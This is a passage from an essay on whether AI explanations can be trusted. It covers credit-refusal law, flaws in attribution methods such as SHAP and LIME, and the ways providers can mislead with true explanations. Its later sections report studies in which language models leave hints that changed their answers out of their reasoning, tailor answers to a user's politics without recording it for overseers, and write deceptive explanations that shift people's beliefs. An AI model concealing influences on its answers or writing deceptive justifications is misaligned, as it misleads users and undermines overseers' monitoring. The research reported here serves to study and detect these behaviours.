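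The start date is not entirely clear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, and the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

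Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay limited to Chapter III would leave its original date of August 2026 unchanged. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the delayed part. A refused borrower could argue that she already has the Article 86 right because the system is listed in Annex III. Her lender could reply that no system listed there is legally high-risk until December 2027. The text supports an argument for either reading, but the lender's seems more natural.

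### US credit refusals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the lender must describe factors it actually considered and may not leave out a principal reason.

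A lender therefore can't omit credit utilisation just because applicants might game it. It needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but this protects the details of the model more than it prevents gaming.

A lender that refuses an application because it suspects fraud must still give a reason. If it thinks a payslip is forged, it can say "unable to verify income", which is one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. An honest applicant then knows to send better evidence, while a forger learns that the payslip failed but not how the lender detected the forgery.

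The duty to give reasons for refusing credit usually doesn't apply when a fraud detector blocks a card payment, because Regulation B generally doesn't treat a refusal to authorise a purchase on an existing account as a refusal of credit. US law also forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported their transactions to the government as suspicious, which is much closer to an explicit rule against helping people evade detection. If the bank closes the customer's checking account after making the report, the credit rules don't require it to give a reason.

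## How can an explanation misdescribe the model?

A US lender must tell a refused applicant which factors it actually considered, but a credit model produces only a score. The lender needs another method to turn that score into reasons. Most such methods are post hoc, meaning they describe a finished model from the outside. The description has to be simpler than the model for people to be able to read it, and the simplification can mislead readers about what the model does even when everyone involved is honest.

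### Two ways to simplify a model

One way to explain a model is to build a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. The weights in this sum are the explanation. LIME looks for a simple *g* that minimises the total of π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over the copies, where *f* is the model, *g* is the surrogate and π(*z*) is the importance of copy *z*, which is greater for copies closer to the original case.

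The other approach, Shapley attribution, produced the refused applicant's attribution in the earlier loan example. It switches features one at a time from reference values to the applicant's values, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order of switching. The reference in that example was a clean credit record, but SHAP, a popular family of tools for estimating Shapley attributions, usually uses an average over many people instead.

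The loan example shows what each method loses, because short history and high utilisation added 4 to the applicant's score only when they occurred together. Suppose we fit one surrogate only to her record and the copies of it that differ in one feature, and another to all 16 combinations of the four features, weighted equally.

| Feature | Shapley attribution | Narrow surrogate | Wide surrogate |
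|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The narrow surrogate correctly predicts the effect of each change made alone, and it correctly ranks utilisation and history highest, because fixing either one would get her the loan. But it implies that fixing both would take 8 points off her score, when it would really take off 4. The wide surrogate spreads its errors more evenly and is wrong about her best option. It predicts that low utilisation would bring her score to −1.5, which the lender would still refuse, but the real model gives −2.5, which would get her the loan.

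Both surrogates come from applying the same method correctly to the same model. They differ only in how wide a range of cases around hers each one is fitted to, a setting that an applicant reading the result would probably never be told about.

### A correct attribution that misleads

An even smaller model shows how a Shapley attribution can mislead. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. All four inputs are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5.

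When both features are 1, the output is 0. If we learn only that the first feature is 1, the expected output stays at 0.5, because the second feature could still make the output 0 or 1. When we learn that the second feature is also 1, the expected output drops to 0. Whichever feature we learn about first therefore gets 0, and the other gets −0.5. Each feature's average over the two orders is −0.25, and the two averages add up to the full drop from 0.5 to 0.

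Changing just one of the two features would raise the output from 0 to 1, and changing both would leave it at 0. Yet a reader will naturally take the explanation to mean that both features are holding the output down and that changing both would raise it.

The reader's guess would have been right for Model B in the table, which has the same attribution but starts at 1 and subtracts 0.5 for each feature that is 1.

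| | Model A (exactly one feature is 1) | Model B (weighted sum) |
|---|---|---|
| Output when both features are 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution to each feature | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Output after changing one feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output after changing both | 0 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the output, the average and the attribution can't tell which model they are dealing with, so they can't know whether to change one feature or both.

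Choosing another reference doesn't solve the problem. If we compare the case with the input where both features are 0, model A outputs 0 for both, and each feature gets an attribution of 0. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters, although changing either one alone would raise the output from its minimum to its maximum.

### What attributions cannot tell a reader

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result similar to the one for two-feature models, but for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have got by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients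 have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight path from a reference input to the case.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output near a particular case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both. The attribution also depends on the model's behaviour around the reference, which may be far from the case, so changing the model there can produce any attribution without affecting its behaviour near the case.

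So no way of reading the attribution is reliable for every model. Any reading rule gives the user some lowest chance of being right among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total the user would get by tossing a coin.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to simple linear models, where these attributions give the right answer. Attributions might also work better on trained models than on the ones in the proof. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and used attributions to guess which way a feature moved the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which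 measure the slope of the output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this kind of conclusion, interpreting Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that the attribution alone couldn't support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

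The paper instead recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. A lender that wants to know whether low utilisation would have led to approval can change that entry and run the model again. Broader questions take more runs. In one of the paper's examples, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a model's sensitivity to small changes in any of ten features. A bank with a fast credit model can easily do that many runs, but an applicant usually can't run the model even once.

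Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a lender's data include total card debt and utilisation, which tend to rise and fall together. Two models trained on slightly different samples may predict equally well, though one relies mostly on debt and the other mostly on utilisation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking places every feature above or below every other. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave some features unranked.

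If a lender refuses an applicant in March for too much debt and in April for high credit utilisation, both reasons could accurately describe the model in use each time, though the applicant might suspect the lender of making them up. Neither reason would establish what makes borrowers risky.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into these disagreements. One recalled an explanation that showed a bankruptcy pushing a model towards refusing a loan, while another showed it pushing the model towards approval. The interviewee would have trusted the refusal if the first explanation was right, but not if the second was.

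The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The dataset had only seven features, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders when explaining a neural network trained on it. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, where each word counts as a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

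Methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. The narrow surrogate and the Shapley attribution disagreed about the loan applicant because they measured different things, and the narrow surrogate's result was more useful to someone planning a single change. But a reader who sees only a ranked list can't tell what it measures.

Practitioners often couldn't tell which explanation to trust either. Krishna and colleagues showed people with a background in the field pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. They picked KernelSHAP most often, in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The same tool rarely beat guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on tabular data.

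Agreement between explanation methods isn't strong evidence of accuracy either. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when Krishna and colleagues applied them to patches of images, but methods with the same flaw can agree on a wrong answer.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. This could make explanations more accurate if the training makes the model behave more simply near each case. It could also just remove the disagreement that warns users an explanation may be wrong. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other ways of testing a model. Afroogh and colleagues are much more hostile to post hoc explanation, but they too accept that the tools help with debugging.

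That defence makes sense for developers. If an attribution suggests that a medical model relies on a hospital's watermark, the developer can remove the watermark and see whether the output changes. If the suggestion is wrong, the developer can find that out and loses only a little time. But the results of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that many of these leads will be false, and that developers should not take a low attribution as a sign that the watermark is harmless. A refused applicant cannot run such a test, and so bears the full harm of an inaccurate explanation.

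### Pictures and patterns that look right

Explanations of image models are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods, including plain gradients, passed this check because their maps changed. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, barely changed.

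A map that looks much the same for a trained network and a scrambled one can't show what the network learned. These maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird could easily think the network had recognised the bird, but a basic edge-detection program would draw a similar outline without recognising anything.

Researchers who study the inside of a model can be misled in a similar way. A common technique is to find the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron, which is one unit of a language model, and look for a shared theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A neuron's top sentences in one collection of text would share a clear theme, so the neuron seemed to represent a simple concept, but its top sentences in another collection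 would share a different theme.

Either result alone could have been mistaken for a real discovery. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the fact that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people might write. They recommended testing any such finding on several datasets. That would catch this error, but a pattern that holds across every available dataset could still fail on a new one.

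### The case for models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should avoid the problem by using models simple enough for people to read directly. She points out that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and the original would be unnecessary. A surrogate that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes it in the other 10 per cent, and a reader usually can't tell which cases those are.

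Rudin also denies that this has to reduce accuracy, at least when the features are meaningful, such as age or debt. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

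The main reply is that some tasks need complex models. A short rule over individual pixels can't recognise a tumour, and Krishna and colleagues note that researchers turned to post hoc explanation because complex models are more accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a patient can likewise be better off with an accurate, well-tested system that nobody understands than with a less accurate one that doctors can follow.

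London's argument may justify using an opaque model, but it does little to justify post hoc explanations, because it relies on testing the model. The argument also suits medicine better than credit. Tests can show that a lender's model is accurate on average, but that doesn't help an applicant find out whether a clerical error caused her refusal. Credit records are also the kind of data for which Rudin's claim about accuracy is most plausible.

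However, a readable model doesn't guarantee a good explanation. The model in the loan example has four features and one interaction, so anyone could check it by hand. But the notice had room for only two reasons, and it misled the applicant.

### Language models that explain themselves

Many recent language models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering, and most will justify an answer afterwards if asked. Both kinds of text read like records of how the model reached its answer but, like the earlier paragraph about unstable employment, they may not be.

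*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether these self-explanations reflect genuine introspection. It also points out that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so the request may change the behaviour the user wants explained. A single run is also weak evidence, because a model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats the same question.

Some self-explanations are easy to check. If one predicts that changing a detail would change the model's answer, a researcher can change the detail and ask again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. Faithful explanations on one task are therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will be faithful on another. Free-form reasoning is harder to check because it often makes no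 definite prediction.

### Testing whether the reasoning mentions a hint

Researchers get around this by introducing a possible cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

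Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In some tests, they ordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always came first. Models shifted towards the first option and gave other reasons for choosing it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied six types of hint to newer models trained to reason at length. Their main result, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

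Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with no clear link to model size.

The same reasoning can look much more or less faithful depending on how researchers score it. For Young's main scores, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure counted the reasoning as faithful if it contained certain keywords, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

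| Hint | Faithful, by the main judge | Faithful, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

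The professor hint shows why the scores diverge. A chain of thought may mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent work. This passes the keyword procedure but would still mislead a reader about what decided the answer.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. He suggests the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how honest any model's reasoning is in general, but they are better evidence that models often leave out something that changed their answer, and that they leave out some influences more than others.

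A model's final answer may reveal less about what influenced it than the reasoning text does. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, although a short answer will naturally leave out much of the reasoning behind it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

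### Influences that arrive indirectly

In ordinary use, a model that works as an assistant may read the user's emails or notes and adjust its answer to suit the user, without anyone planting a professor's opinion in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models with public weights in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives information about the user's politics, either in the user's message or from a tool that the model appears to have called. The information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's preference.

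The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the information. Among answers that matched the user's preference, they measured how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the information came from a tool than from a user message, and less common when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

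Suppose half of the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning shows this in 40 per cent of those answers. Then 30 per cent of all answers, or 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), follow the preference with no record of this for an overseer to find. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made no consistent difference. Asking them to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models, but sometimes only because disclosure of information in the user's message got worse.

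The measure is demanding because it requires an explicit statement of intent. A second judge model produced higher rates of disclosure but the same main conclusions. These conclusions matter because a person checking an assistant's work can easily see what the user typed, but is less likely to have read all the emails the assistant retrieved.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted information. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposite questions and justifying each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves less often than others, but still did so at times.

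### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with reasoning that misdescribes the model. Any short text about a large calculation must leave things out, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may still describe part of what the model did.

They examined three small models on questions where the hint test rated at least 80 per cent of the reasoning unfaithful. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

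They also generated many versions of the reasoning for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 versions. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. Generating more versions hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in data attached to the question or in a pattern of symbols.

This is a good objection to calling all such reasoning a fabrication, but it is less reassuring for a reader, who normally sees only one explanation. Even if each attempt had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts mentioned it. An omission can also do as much harm as a false statement, because someone who doesn't know that the professor's opinion decided the answer can't predict that the answer will change without it.

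### Explanations that help, until they don't

Prediction offers a more direct test of what a reader gains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements about cases such as heart patients or employees who might resign. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a similar case, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

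(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for instance, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks, and it is the best evidence so far that self-explanations are more than plausible stories.

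But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

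A reader of the first explanation would have expected the car to continue in both versions. The reader couldn't have detected the problem from the wording, because the principle is reasonable and fits the first answer perfectly. The average benefit is real, but readers can't use it to decide whether to believe a particular explanation. The predictors in this study were also models, so the results don't show how much people would learn.

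Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that models may do more of their work without writing it down, so even an accurate chain of thought would cover less of what a model did. They list five things developers should report, including how faithful the reasoning is and whether outsiders can inspect it. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, and that the figures these companies publish come mostly from private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat.

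## Can the party giving an explanation use it to mislead?

An explanation can mislead even when everyone involved is honest, but its provider often has something to gain from how people read it. A lender that refuses an applicant usually chooses the explanation method, the wording and the amount of detail. It benefits if the applicant accepts the refusal, because an applicant who suspects an error or discrimination may complain to a regulator or sue. A company that sells diagnostic software has a similar interest in explanations that lead doctors to follow its advice.

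Bordt et al. (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that most requests for explanations arise where the provider and recipient have opposing interests. In their view, post hoc methods are too ambiguous to achieve the purpose of explanation laws. US lenders, for example, must give their principal reasons for refusing an applicant, but they have some choice over the comparison group that determines those reasons. The argument is weaker where interests coincide. A developer gains nothing by misleading herself about her own model, and a lender that wants an applicant to return has a reason to give her useful advice.

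### Choosing among true explanations

The applicant in the earlier loan example would have qualified with low utilisation, with a longer credit history, or without both her late payments and her credit inquiries. The lender could truthfully tell her any of these. It can mention the late payments if it wants her to feel she deserved the refusal, or utilisation if it also sells loans for paying off card debt. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) attribute this freedom to disagreement between explanation methods, which lets a provider with several possible explanations for one decision give the one that benefits it.

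*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case in which Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob truthfully tells her that she would have qualified if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. Bob never tells her that she would also have qualified the first time if she had been a man. Because his advice worked, she has no reason to suspect anything.

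Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, but he gave one that changes two features and withheld one that changes only one. Hinns and colleagues therefore call his explanation cherry-picked, meaning that another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. Under this definition, a lender that openly prefers explanations that encourage people to repay debt doesn't cherry-pick when it gives one. But a provider can look at all the explanations first and then announce whichever reasonable criterion favours the one it likes.

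The researchers tested how easily an auditor could catch a provider that lied about how it chose explanations. The provider claimed to choose those with the fewest changes but avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and could rerun everything. Every explanation in the first ten cases fitted the stated criterion, but eight in the first 100 did not, so a small audit would have cleared the provider.

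Detection gets harder when the auditor doesn't know the random settings used to generate the explanations. In 25 of 100 comparisons, explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than unrestricted ones, because the search for explanations involves chance. An auditor who judged them by their quality could easily have favoured the provider that was hiding sensitive features. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should make providers follow a fixed, reproducible procedure instead of relying on detection afterwards. They also review research showing that a provider can manipulate the explanations used in an audit to hide a model's bias.

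### A biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much a misleading explanation can increase trust. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

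The researchers then used real bail records to build a model that did the opposite. It relied on race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted it to use. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
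|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance. The difference between either figure and 9.1 per cent is much too large to be chance. Mentioning jail and missed court dates did not increase trust when race and gender were also mentioned, and the students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender.

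The third explanation could leave out race and gender and still match 98.2 per cent of the model's predictions because other facts about a defendant partly reveal both. It therefore summarised the predictions well but gave a false account of which facts the model used. The students needed to know which facts it used to judge whether it was fair. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of the students evidently still drew the wrong conclusion.

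Six other students could explore different explanations themselves, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result fits the idea that a provider has less power to mislead when the recipient chooses the questions.

### Explanations written to deceive

A language model can argue for a conclusion that somebody else has already chosen. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive such arguments are. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences such as "This is FALSE because…" for true and false news headlines. GPT-3 never decided whether a headline was true, so its explanations couldn't be faithful to any decision. A lender would produce the same kind of text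 if it refused someone a loan for one reason and asked a language model to justify the refusal with another.

In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw a verdict from an AI system and could revise their answer, which gave 11,780 observations. Some participants saw only verdicts, while others also saw explanations. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback. The averages below are calculated from the regression that Danry and colleagues report.

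| Feedback | Average belief in true headlines | Average belief in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

Deceptive verdicts alone caused most of the shift in belief in the wrong direction. Adding deceptive explanations shifted belief by a further quarter of a point for both true and false headlines. With only a deceptive verdict, participants still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, but with an explanation they found the false ones slightly more believable.

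Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. For headlines, people changed their ratings by about 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it doesn't prove that deceptive explanations are better arguments, because honest feedback will often confirm what someone already thinks and leave less to change.

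Explanations also didn't clearly add to the effect of deceptive verdicts among another 610 people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The verdicts alone moved this group further than they moved the headline group, perhaps because people have less reason to doubt a verdict about an obscure fact.

A deceptive explanation for a false headline misled participants less when it was logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. Suppose a headline falsely claims that a city has banned cars. "True because many residents cycle" is invalid, whereas "true because a ban on all cars took effect in May" is valid but false. A careful reader can notice that cycling doesn't imply a ban, but has to look up whether the ban exists. Invalid explanations weakened the effect of deception on false headlines by about 0.35 points (*p* = 0.02), but made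 no reliable difference when the headline was true.

The study found no evidence that people who scored well on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one reason.

The researchers filtered GPT-3's explanations for relevance, so the results apply to a deceiver who selects good material, and they cover only short-term effects. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that language models can also persuade people of false theories.

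### Misleading people by accident

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) distinguishes dark patterns from explainability pitfalls. A dark pattern is deliberately designed to trick users into acting against their own interests, while an explainability pitfall is a harmful effect of an explanation that its designer neither intended nor expected.

Their example comes from a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders to fetch food. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only its numerical estimates of how good each available action was. The numbers didn't show why one action was better than another, and they were unlabelled, so viewers didn't know which number belonged to which action.

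Viewers with and without a background in AI trusted this robot too much anyway, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking, and one said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many of them expected to use the numbers later, even though they couldn't make sense of them at the time. Viewers without that background thought the robot must be clever because they couldn't understand the numbers.

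The researchers showed the numbers in good faith. But a company that read their study and added meaningless figures to its product to win trust would be using a dark pattern, even if the screen looked the same. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that providers could combine explanations with psychological data about users to encourage unwarranted trust.

Intention matters when deciding whom to punish, but outsiders can rarely prove it, and users suffer the same harm whether or not the provider meant to mislead them. Ehsan and Riedl don't think good intentions excuse a designer who failed to look for such effects. If a provider has evidence that an explanation misleads people and keeps it because it increases sales, it is hard to call the harm accidental.

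### Exaggerating the risk of gaming

An institution can also avoid explaining itself by claiming that people would game the explanation. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why institutions may overstate this danger. Disclosure can expose an institution to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while many of the benefits go to other people, such as applicants who correct errors in their records. An agency that spent too little on its model's accuracy benefits from secrecy whether or not anyone would game the model.

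Secrecy can also make a system less safe. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to argue that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting many people to examine it. That argument applies better to software flaws, which developers can fix once someone finds them, than to fraud signals that stop working once thieves know about them.

A selfish motive doesn't make a claim false, though. A card company may want to avoid scrutiny and still be right that explaining its model would help thieves. An outsider therefore learns more by testing the claim than by guessing the motive.

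An honest institution should be able to say which feature people would change to game the system, why the change would be worth the effort, and why it would lead to a wrong decision. Cofone and Strandburg discuss New York City's school admissions, which depend partly on random lottery numbers. Officials defend keeping the process secret partly by saying that parents would game it. But a family can't change a random number, so knowing it could affect only which schools the family applies to. Officials would need to explain why that would be harmful.

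The risk of gaming should also justify withholding only information that people could use to game the model. A model's goal and training data aren't information of this kind, so an institution that withholds them along with the model's weights needs another reason for keeping the goal and training data secret. It also needs another reason if it refuses to show the model to an auditor in confidence, since the auditor isn't applying for anything. It may have a legitimate worry about leaks or trade secrets, but it should have to defend that separately.

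Cofone and Strandburg also want institutions to publish how often their systems make each kind of mistake, and for which groups. If the errors fall mainly on one group or are mostly one kind, the institution would have to justify its secrecy or disclose more. For example, a court may face public anger when a released defendant commits a crime but hear little about the harmless people it detained, so it has a reason to tolerate needless detentions. Lopsided errors don't prove bad faith, since a cancer screening programme may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour.

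They argue that institutions can publish these error rates without enabling gaming. An agency worried about gangs with stolen identities, the exception in the UK benefits case, could give the full figures to an auditor and publish a less detailed version. The public could still see from that version whether the errors were badly uneven.

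## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong outputs?

Danry and colleagues deceived their participants deliberately, but most wrong advice from AI systems isn't designed to deceive. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model sees explanations for both its right and wrong answers. The explanations might help her tell the two apart if she can recognise a bad reason, but they might also make every answer more convincing and so increase over-reliance.

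### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test this by giving groups of people the same cases with different kinds of help. One group sees only the AI's prediction, and another also sees an explanation. The difference in their results is the effect of the explanation. Comparing the second group with people who had no help would mix that effect with the effect of the prediction. The researchers then look separately at the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

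An invented example shows why they split the results. An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly. Anyone who rejects one of the 20 wrong answers gets that question right.

| What people see | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| An explanation that makes every answer more convincing | 72 | 10 | 82 |
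| An explanation that helps people spot errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |

Both explanations improve the average, but the first makes people worse at catching mistakes. If a study reported only the average (the last column), the first explanation would look like a success.

In an influential early experiment of this kind, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. Many newer experiments use much more fluent explanations, written by language models.

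### Medical students and exam cases

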